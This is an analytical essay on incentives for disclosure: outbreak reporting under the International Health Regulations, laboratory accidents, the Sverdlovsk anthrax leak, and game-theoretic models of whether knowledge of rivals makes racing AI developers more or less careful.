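China's early silence didn't break international rules. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* explains that the regulations then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to WHO within 24 hours. Countries often hid outbreaks of those diseases too, because they feared losing trade and tourists.

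### What a delay costs

Late warning of an outbreak does more damage than late warning of a faulty valve, because the number of cases keeps multiplying. If cases double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by

2^(*d*/*T*)

If cases double every five days, a 20-day delay allows four doublings, so the response starts with 16 times as many cases. Doctors who could have started with 100 patients and 1,000 contacts to trace would instead start with 1,600 patients and 16,000 contacts. A city's own nurses might manage the smaller caseload, but probably not the larger one.

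Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66 percent fewer COVID-19 cases by the end of that February if it had acted one week earlier, 86 percent fewer if it had acted two weeks earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. Exponential growth with a five-day doubling time gives almost the same reductions of 62, 86 and 95 percent. If cases double every 20 days, a 20-day delay only doubles their number. Prompt reporting therefore matters most for the fastest-spreading diseases, but officials also have the least time to confirm those outbreaks before reporting them.

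### A duty to report, and a way round silence

After SARS, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations. The new version, agreed in 2005 and in force since June 2007, replaced a list of three notifiable diseases with a test. Officials ask whether an event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of the answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. A few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, always require notification.

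The International Health Regulations treat the risk of travel bans as a reason to report an outbreak, although it is one of the main reasons governments keep quiet. Governments have 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization, but that period starts when officials finish their assessment, not when a doctor sees the first patient. Officials have 48 hours to assess urgent reports, but an outsider can rarely tell when a local official first heard about a case.

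The Regulations also let WHO use unofficial sources. WHO may hear of an outbreak from a newspaper, a doctor or a service such as ProMED, an email network where specialists share reports of disease. It can then ask the government to confirm the report, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's help, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

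Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, examined 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 and found that unofficial sources were the first to report 39 percent of them publicly. Those reports came a median of 23 days after the outbreak began, compared with 33 days when a government reported first. The ten-day difference could easily be due to chance, and it almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS. Unofficial sources are probably more useful for revealing outbreaks that governments don't report than for speeding up reporting in general.

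### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. ProMED had circulated a leaked notice from the same commission a few hours earlier. WHO asked the Chinese government about the cases on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January. So the system for getting information about outbreaks that a government hasn't reported worked, though a little late.

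People still disagree about how much China hid in the weeks that followed. The government says it informed the world promptly. Its critics point out that on 3 January the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues. Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but none was made public until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's team released it without official permission. Officials confirmed only on 20 January that the disease spread between people, having said until then that they had no clear evidence of it. If cases were doubling every five days, they multiplied 16-fold between the notice of 31 December and that confirmation.

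Other governments then wasted much of the warning they received. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response for WHO, thought the declaration could have come a week earlier. It also called February a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen. An earlier and franker report from Wuhan would have helped China's own doctors, but it might have done less for countries that ignored the warning.

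Nobody has settled where SARS-CoV-2 came from. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group on the question judged that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the early genetic sequences and laboratory safety records the group had requested. If the virus did come from animals, China has withheld records that could help clear the Wuhan laboratories.

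### How travel bans punish honest countries

In 1994 India reported an outbreak of plague that killed 56 people. Under WHO's rules, countries were supposed to monitor travellers from India but not turn them away. Many countries restricted travel anyway, and India lost an estimated $2.3 billion in trade and tourism.

A government might delay reporting a cluster of a new disease because reporting can cost it more than silence. Suppose that if it reports the cluster, doctors contain the disease, but other countries close their borders and the country loses $2 billion. If it says nothing, there is a one-in-ten chance that the disease spreads and costs the country $10 billion, so silence costs it $1 billion on average. An epidemic might also cost the rest of the world $100 billion, so silence costs other countries $10 billion on average, but the government doesn't pay that.

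Unofficial sources change the calculation less than one might hope. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that journalists expose the outbreak, after which the borders close and doctors contain it. Silence now costs the country

(0.5 × $2 billion) + (0.5 × $1 billion) = $1.5 billion

on average, which is still less than the cost of reporting. Honesty becomes the cheaper choice only if countries that get caught suffer more than countries that own up. If exposure costs $4 billion, silence costs $2.5 billion on average and the government does better to report. These figures are invented, but other countries control the comparison that matters, because they decide whether to treat an honest reporter better than a concealer.

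In practice, countries often punish a country that reports an outbreak honestly. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) recorded whether and when each of WHO's 194 members restricted trade or travel during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. WHO had advised against general bans, but 44 countries imposed restrictions. Guinea reported its first cases in March 2014, and only two countries imposed restrictions before WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. The other 42 did so after the declaration, nearly half of them within two weeks.

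The severity of the outbreak doesn't explain this timing, because countries stopped adding barriers about 90 days after the declaration, while cases and deaths were still rising. News coverage explains some of it, but Worsnop found that countries were unusually likely to add barriers in the two weeks after the declaration, even after allowing for coverage. The evidence comes from one outbreak, and other events may have alarmed governments too, since a second wave of barriers followed the first transmission of Ebola inside the United States that October. WHO could have published the names of countries that imposed unjustified barriers, but it didn't over Ebola or over the 2009 flu pandemic, when 47 countries had ignored its advice. WHO depends on those countries for money and cooperation.

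South Africa had a similar experience in 2021. Its scientists found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus in samples from early November, and the country notified WHO on 24 November, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. Within days, Britain and many other countries stopped flights from southern Africa. In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that other countries had not been treated the same way when they found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa.

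A travel ban can still help the country that imposes it. If a ban keeps out nine in ten infected travellers, the epidemic at home is delayed by about 3.3 doublings. Cases of the variant, which WHO named Omicron, doubled about every two and a half days in Britain, so such a ban would have given Britain roughly eight more days for vaccination. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when, according to *Omicron*, a review of the episode, the variant was already dominant there. The gain was small, and only Britain benefited. If the bans lead the next government that finds a variant to wait two weeks before reporting it, every country loses more time than Britain gained.

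Some countries report outbreaks late because they lack laboratories, but Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019), which examined outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found that unwillingness to report also caused delays. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* used meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002 and found that rewards and penalties both affect whether countries report. After a 1987 outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia tightened its vaccination rules for visitors, and fewer African countries then reported meningitis. After another outbreak in 1996, international agencies began supplying vaccine to countries that reported one, and some countries that had not reported before started to do so. The offer was valuable because a meningitis vaccine already existed. It is harder to reward a country for reporting a disease that nobody can yet treat.

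### Are countries reporting faster?

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to its discovery and 32 days to the first public announcement. Both delays shrank over the period. About 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days before 2007, and none did afterwards.

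It is less clear that the new Regulations caused the improvement. Discovery was much faster after they took effect in June 2007, but when Kluberg and colleagues tested other cutoff dates, the largest improvement came two years earlier, in 2005. The speed of public announcements did not change significantly after 2007. Cheaper internet access and the shock of SARS could explain much of the progress. The study also covers only outbreaks that WHO eventually announced, so it leaves out any that a government successfully hid.

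The least democratic quarter of countries discovered outbreaks after a median of 10 days, but the public heard about them only after about 32. In the most democratic quarter, discovery took 17 days and the public heard after 23. Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across the whole range, since countries in the middle were slow at both. Still, a shortage of laboratories would not explain why a government that knows about an outbreak says nothing for three weeks.

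Some countries now measure themselves against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the health authorities within one day, and complete the first response within another seven. Thailand met all three targets in half of the 827 events with full data between January 2024 and June 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. In Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection* recorded obstacles to notification in only 15 percent of events, compared with 57 percent for detection and 82 percent for the early response. These notifications are mostly from local staff to their own authorities, who can't ban flights. Where reporting carries little penalty, detection and response seem to be the weaker steps.

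### The new rules

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and new arrangements to help poorer countries pay for their health defences. They did not create penalties for countries that report late or impose needless travel or trade bans. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

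The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, comes closer to rewarding countries for honesty. Under a planned annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The 1996 meningitis scheme offered a similar bargain on a small scale.

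Countries can't sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and they missed their first deadline of May 2026. In September they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a germ, and which germs the system should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes described considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new deadline is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

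### Accidents in laboratories

In 2004, less than a year after SARS was eradicated from the general population, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught it at work. They passed it to other people, and one researcher's mother died.

The US government classes several dozen germs and toxins as "select agents" because it considers them especially dangerous. Any US laboratory that holds one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The laboratory must tell the programme immediately if it loses a sample, or if a germ escapes containment or exposes a worker, and must send a written report within seven days. The programme publishes yearly totals without naming the laboratories. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, has its own rules for genetic engineering. Laboratories must notify it within 24 hours when an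 organism escapes containment, according to *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025).

The NIH rules apply to institutions that take NIH money, and the select agent rules cover only listed germs, so a private laboratory working on an unlisted germ may have no federal duty to report an accident. Regulators may not know the laboratory exists. In 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, discovered an unlicensed laboratory after noticing a garden hose running into a building that was supposed to be empty.

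Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, searched official papers, news reports and the scientific literature for cases in which people released or were exposed to especially dangerous germs, by accident or on purpose. They found 71 cases, only three of which would have turned up in a review of medical papers. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a broader count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Mistakes in following procedures accounted for about 69 percent.

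Both counts are certainly too low, since workers expect blame for an accident and laboratories fear losing their funding, as Manheim and Lewis point out. Many of the American cases on their list are public only because a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, used freedom of information law to request universities' safety records between 2003 and 2006. Only some universities answered. The number of known accidents rises after 2003 partly because of these requests, though research on these germs also expanded after the anthrax letters of 2001.

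Old military records suggest that many laboratory infections can go undisclosed. A review of medical files from the US biological weapons programme found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, six times as many as all the events on Manheim and Lewis's list. The programme had kept its own count, but the public saw the full figure only decades later. Laboratories were less safe then, so the comparison doesn't show what share of accidents modern researchers hide.

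The largest event on the list, a flu strain that appeared in 1977 and infected millions of people, is also one of the least understood. Researchers are now almost certain that human action introduced the strain, which may have come from a vaccine trial, a laboratory or a weapons programme. Nobody reported an accident, and the people responsible may never have known that one had happened.

An accident at Texas A&M University shows both the value of reporting accidents and the temptation to suppress the reports. A professor there had invented a supposedly foolproof chamber for exposing animals to airborne germs. In 2006 a researcher caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning the chamber. The same kind of chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year. Texas A&M didn't report the infection to the government until the watchdog group the Sunshine Project uncovered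 it in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. A prompt report might have warned other laboratories that used the chamber, just as United's report of its near miss could have warned TWA.

But American laboratories lack the protection that made pilots willing to report safety problems. A select agent report goes to the programme that can suspend a laboratory's work, and the same arrangement failed in aviation in 1975. NASA's solution would only partly work in laboratories, because doctors tracing contacts need to know which worker may have caught a dangerous germ. A confidential reporting system could still cover torn gloves, failed alarms and other incidents that infected nobody.

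US policy has recently moved towards heavier penalties. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a germ more harmful or infectious. It paused federal funding for such work and called for a new oversight policy within 120 days, a deadline the White House missed. Institutions would have to report this research, and the government would publish information about it. Anyone who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The threat gives universities a reason to comply, but it also gives scientists a reason to describe an unexpected and alarming result as harmless. Publishing details of the research can also be dangerous.

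### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed meat from sick animals. Newspapers and posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and police burned it at checkpoints on the roads into the city. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, so a leak from a weapons plant would have exposed a serious violation. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented a detailed account of 96 infections, 79 of which they attributed to eating contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues attended and found the account plausible, but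 wanted more evidence.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs what happened without the hospital files. The team gathered its evidence in the city in 1992 and 1993, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government list, drawn up to compensate families, named 68 people who had died. Gravestones confirmed most of the names, and local pathologists had kept their notes from 42 autopsies. The team asked relatives where each victim had been living and working in early April 1979.

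The team mapped the victims' probable daytime locations. Of the 66 victims they could place, 60 were in a strip about four kilometres long, with the military laboratory at its northern end. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the victims lived elsewhere but had attended army classes next to the laboratory, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the line for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month, according to weather records from the city's airport, so bad meat can't explain the pattern of deaths.

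Meselson and colleagues estimated that the leak could have released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. They didn't learn what caused it. According to later accounts, it happened because workers removed a filter for cleaning and didn't replace it in time.

The false story probably led to more deaths. Anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, so antibiotics can save people who have already inhaled the spores. Doctors identified the disease only on 11 April, and then gave antibiotics to patients' households. In the team's list of cases, at least 27 of the 66 people who died did not fall ill until 12 April or later, ten days or more after the leak. If someone had told the doctors about the leak and the wind on 2 April, they could have known which streets and factories to treat first.

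### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Instead, its members have agreed since 1987 to send one another a yearly declaration. It covers, among other things, their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since 1991, any past weapons programme. Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the members submitted one in any given year.

When many countries file no declaration, a missing one is almost useless as a warning. In Grossman's model, buyers suspect any seller who says nothing, but many of the convention's silent members are small countries with few officials to fill in the forms. Suppose 90 countries send nothing and three of them have secret weapons programmes. An analyst who suspected all 90 of having one would be wrong about 87 of them. The three could also send false declarations and look more cooperative than the other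 87.

The Soviet Union sent declarations from the first year while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The newsletter that published Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* had urged the Soviet Union and the United States to open their newly declared defence laboratories to each other's scientists. Such visits can reveal what a form leaves out, though they may also expose secrets unrelated to weapons.

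An unchecked declaration is still useful if it can be checked later. It commits a government to a list of sites, so a defector, a satellite photograph or a visiting scientist can reveal an omission that the government then has to explain. It also helps an honest country answer questions about a laboratory before they turn into accusations. It is least useful against a government that expects to keep outsiders away, as in Sverdlovsk, where families waited 13 years for anyone to investigate whether the wind had carried the anthrax.

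## When developers are racing, does knowing more about rivals make them more careful?

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that scientists might soon be able to build an atomic bomb, and that Germany might be working on one. Germany never came close, and in 1947 *Newsweek* reported Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. His regret suggests that knowing more about a rival can lead racers to take fewer risks, but researchers who have modelled such races find that only some kinds of knowledge have this effect.

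### Capability, hazard and method

A company racing to build more powerful AI could reveal how capable its systems are, for example by announcing that its newest model can do a week's programming unaided. This would show a rival how far behind it is. Revealing a hazard, such as a model that helped a test user design a pathogen, would give the rival a reason to be careful. Revealing a safety method, such as a way of training that model to refuse such requests, would make it easier for the rival to be careful.

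In practice, information about risks and information about capabilities overlap. For example, a company can't warn that its model finds serious flaws in widely used software without also revealing that it has built such a model.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

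A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower stops finding it worthwhile to cut corners when

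*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*

which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. A leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, and the chance is 90 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't tell whether a rival is close behind. A strong team expects to win and is careful, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. The table applies the formulas to two teams with full enmity.

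| Maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In the last row, public knowledge is dangerous in the 19 percent of races where the teams are within 1 point of each other, while private knowledge is dangerous only in the 4 percent where both teams are below 2 points.

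Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but companies that constantly test their models are no longer in it.

Despite this "curse of too much information", public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill. For example, if *e* and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they also know each other's.

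Lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a pledge by AI firms to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. If firms with full enmity each pledge half to causes they all value as much as their own profits, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.5, and the leader can maintain twice as much safety. They also found that firms would often still want to make the pledge after learning who was ahead.

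### How surely a small lead wins

In the model above the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states, *i* and *j*, compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, as before, and state *i* expects a payoff of

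*s_i* × *P_i* + (1 − η) × *s_j* × *P_j*

where η is enmity and *P* is each state's chance of winning. That chance comes from a contest function:

*P_i* = exp(*m* *k_i*) / [exp(*m* *k_i*) + exp(*m* *k_j*)]

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how likely a state with a small lead is to win. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 10, and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

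Decisiveness matters most when rivals know they are evenly matched. With these payoffs and full enmity, each of two equal states chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, up to the maximum of 1. At *m* = 2 both choose the maximum, because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the extra danger. They choose 0.5 at *m* = 4 and 0.1 at *m* = 20.

Revealing capabilities makes states more careful if it shows a wide gap between them, because the laggard can't catch up by taking risks and the leader doesn't need to take them. If it shows that they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. As decisiveness falls, close rivals become more careful, but they do so more slowly when they can't see each other's capabilities, because a weak state still takes risks for fear of being behind.

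Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6, where a developer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high when researchers are improving an existing technology. On that view, the AI race has probably become more decisive since 2013, but nobody has measured decisiveness in a real race.

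The result also depends on several simplifications. The model assumes that each state's capability is fixed, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and both states know how decisive the race is. It also assumes that information comes from outside and that everyone believes it. Finally, only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause disasters too, everyone took less care, because each state got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

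The model's most important simplification is that each state chooses how much safety to adopt only once, at the same time as its rival. A state can't slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival doesn't.

### Seeing a rival slow down

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what firms would need to see in order to stop.

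In the model, two firms develop a technology, and the further the leading firm takes it, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop, provided the other does. If each can immediately see what the other is doing, stopping is easy, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

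If one firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the firm that stopped loses ground while the rival keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, it is rational for each firm to continue because it expects the other to, and both continue until disaster occurs. But faster news can also prevent an early stop that both firms would otherwise have made, because firms that only partly trust each other may use it to wait for the rival to stop first.

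A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest case, the danger is a constant hazard λ whenever the leader is too far ahead of safety research:

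- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms race whatever they can see, because the profits from racing outweigh the danger.
- If λ lies between that level and (1 − *g*)α, firms can hold each other back only if neither can hide a new model for long. A firm with a hidden model can build up a lead before its rival reacts.
- If λ is higher still, restraint can last however long models stay hidden, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm with a head start.

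Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier. But when firms can hide their models, racing is still possible in all three cases. Seeing that a rival has slowed down makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

These results are compatible with Armstrong's. A single announcement of a rival's capabilities can frighten a firm by showing how close the rival is, while continuous monitoring can reassure it by showing whether the rival is still racing. Both effects may have appeared in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where people played a simplified race. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment supports the idea that rivals copy each other's behaviour, though a laboratory game can't reproduce the money and status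 at stake in a real company.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may also delay releasing its AI for a selfish reason, to learn from its rivals' experience.

### When a warning gives away progress

Laboratories choose much of what their rivals learn, but a laboratory that reports a danger may also unintentionally reveal how advanced its research is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has solid evidence of a danger and can publish a warning. Defenders respond to the warning, for example by patching vulnerable software. But because advanced systems are more likely to have dangerous abilities, a rival can also infer that the laboratory may be ahead. The rival can then keep to its plans or start its next research push earlier.

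An example needs a few numbers:

- *q* = 0.6 is the chance that a laboratory that has found a danger is advanced.
- *u* = 0.5 is how likely the rival must think this is before speeding up is worth the cost and the risk.
- *K_L* = 1 and *K_H* = 2 are what a less advanced and an advanced laboratory lose if the rival speeds up. The advanced one has a more valuable lead to lose.
- *C* = 6 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Costs range evenly from 0 to *C*.
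- *b* is the laboratory's benefit from reporting, including any reward.

If the rival speeds up after a warning with probability *x*, the share of less advanced laboratories that report is (*b* − *K_L* *x*)/*C*, and the share of advanced ones is (*b* − *K_H* *x*)/*C*. Advanced laboratories report less often because they lose more when the rival speeds up (*K_H* > *K_L*).

Take *b* = 2. If the rival never reacted, a third of each kind of laboratory would report. Advanced laboratories would then send 60 percent of the warnings, and the rival would do better to speed up. If the rival always reacted, no advanced laboratory would report, and the rival would be chasing laboratories with little worth catching. The stable outcome lies between the two. The rival speeds up half the time, 17 percent of advanced laboratories and 25 percent of the others report, and exactly half of the warnings come from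 advanced laboratories. That leaves the rival indifferent. In general *x* = *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*) = 4

Raising the reward *b* from 2 to 3 increases the share of dangers reported from 20 to 30 percent, but also increases the chance that a warning triggers acceleration from 50 to 75 percent. Half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories. Anyone who judged the reward by the published warnings would see more of them, and might not notice that the rival was accelerating more often in response.

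Even so, Ding proves that purely voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident. A laboratory that gets no outside reward for issuing a warning gains from it only because the laboratory would also suffer in an accident. If the warning made an accident more likely on balance, the laboratory would be putting itself in greater danger for no benefit, so it would keep quiet.

An outside reward removes this safeguard. In Ding's example, a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival's acceleration adds 4. The laboratory would lose 25 in an accident, so without a reward it gains 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 from reporting.

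| Benefit from reporting (*b*) | Share of dangers reported | Chance that a warning triggers acceleration | Average change in accident risk per warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 7.5% | 19% | −2.25 points |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | −1 point |
| 3 | 30% | 75% | 0 |

A moderate reward is slightly better than none, because the extra warnings more than make up for the extra acceleration. At *b* = 3 the two cancel out, and anything higher makes accidents more likely.

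Forcing every laboratory to publish would be worse still in this example. The rival would know that 60 percent of warnings came from advanced laboratories, so it would speed up after every warning, adding a point of risk each time. This objection to compulsory disclosure differs from Polinsky and Shavell's worry that firms will stop testing, and it applies only if rivals can read the reports.

Confidential reporting avoids much of the problem. Suppose *b* is 2 and laboratories can warn defenders privately for the same reward. A private warning reaches fewer defenders and cuts the accident risk by only 2 percentage points. Some advanced laboratories switch to private reporting, so the chance that a public warning triggers acceleration falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. The share of dangers reported by either route rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the average cut in accident risk per danger found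 grows from 0.2 to about 0.7 percentage points.

The guarantee about voluntary warnings fails if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the acceleration endangers strangers. It also fails if the laboratory gains publicity from the warning, since publicity is an outside reward. If a laboratory's lead is too large to overcome, news of it may discourage the rival instead of speeding it up.

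Ding contrasts this approach with models in which firms don't control what they can observe about each other. Ding includes in that group the work of Emery-Xu's and Fudenberg's teams and *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026), by Bruno Biais, Augustin Landier and Xavier Vives.

### Sharing safety methods

Safety methods look like the safest thing to share. In Armstrong's model, a method that halves the speed lost to safety has the same effect as doubling μ. For two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, moving from the first row of the earlier table to the second cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. It is best if every team has the method, since nobody knows for certain who will win.

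However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, warns that making a technology safer can encourage people to use it. Suppose a weapon has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and no state is willing to deploy it. A new method cuts the chance to 4 percent, and one state decides this is acceptable and deploys the weapon. The risk has risen from zero to 4 percent, even though the weapon is safer. The study predicts this kind of offsetting when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If they already are, making those technologies safer encourages less new use.

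Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so each side has a reason to keep its word, even if neither can monitor the other perfectly. But when the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

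### The German bomb and other tests

Einstein's regret fits the idea that fear of an unseen rival encourages risk. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but some scientists kept worrying until the first test.

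The Americans kept building the bomb after they learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. Their investigators found the evidence in papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States wanted it for the war against Japan. Better information in 1939 might have prevented the project from starting, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb.

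Germany also had no obvious way to provide that information, because no American general would have believed a wartime German announcement that it had no bomb.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans became more secretive and spent far more. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone would explain much of the change.

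The Cold War examples are also mixed. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States launched its own within four months. This looks like a close rival reacting to a public display of capability. Also that October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and American planners, who couldn't verify this, feared they were far behind. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles to their own 40. The United States still expanded its arsenal to more than 1,000 by 1965, which counts against the idea that a leader slows down when it knows it is far ahead.

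These cases can't settle the argument, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model's predictions. Also, the models describe how much care developers take, and a bigger arsenal doesn't necessarily mean less care.

### Rivals in the AI industry

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see a danger of repeating the mistake Einstein regretted, which was overestimating a rival. American politicians and executives speak of a race with China, but the paper argues that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that is right, accurate information about China's plans could make the United States more careful. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who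 is ahead.

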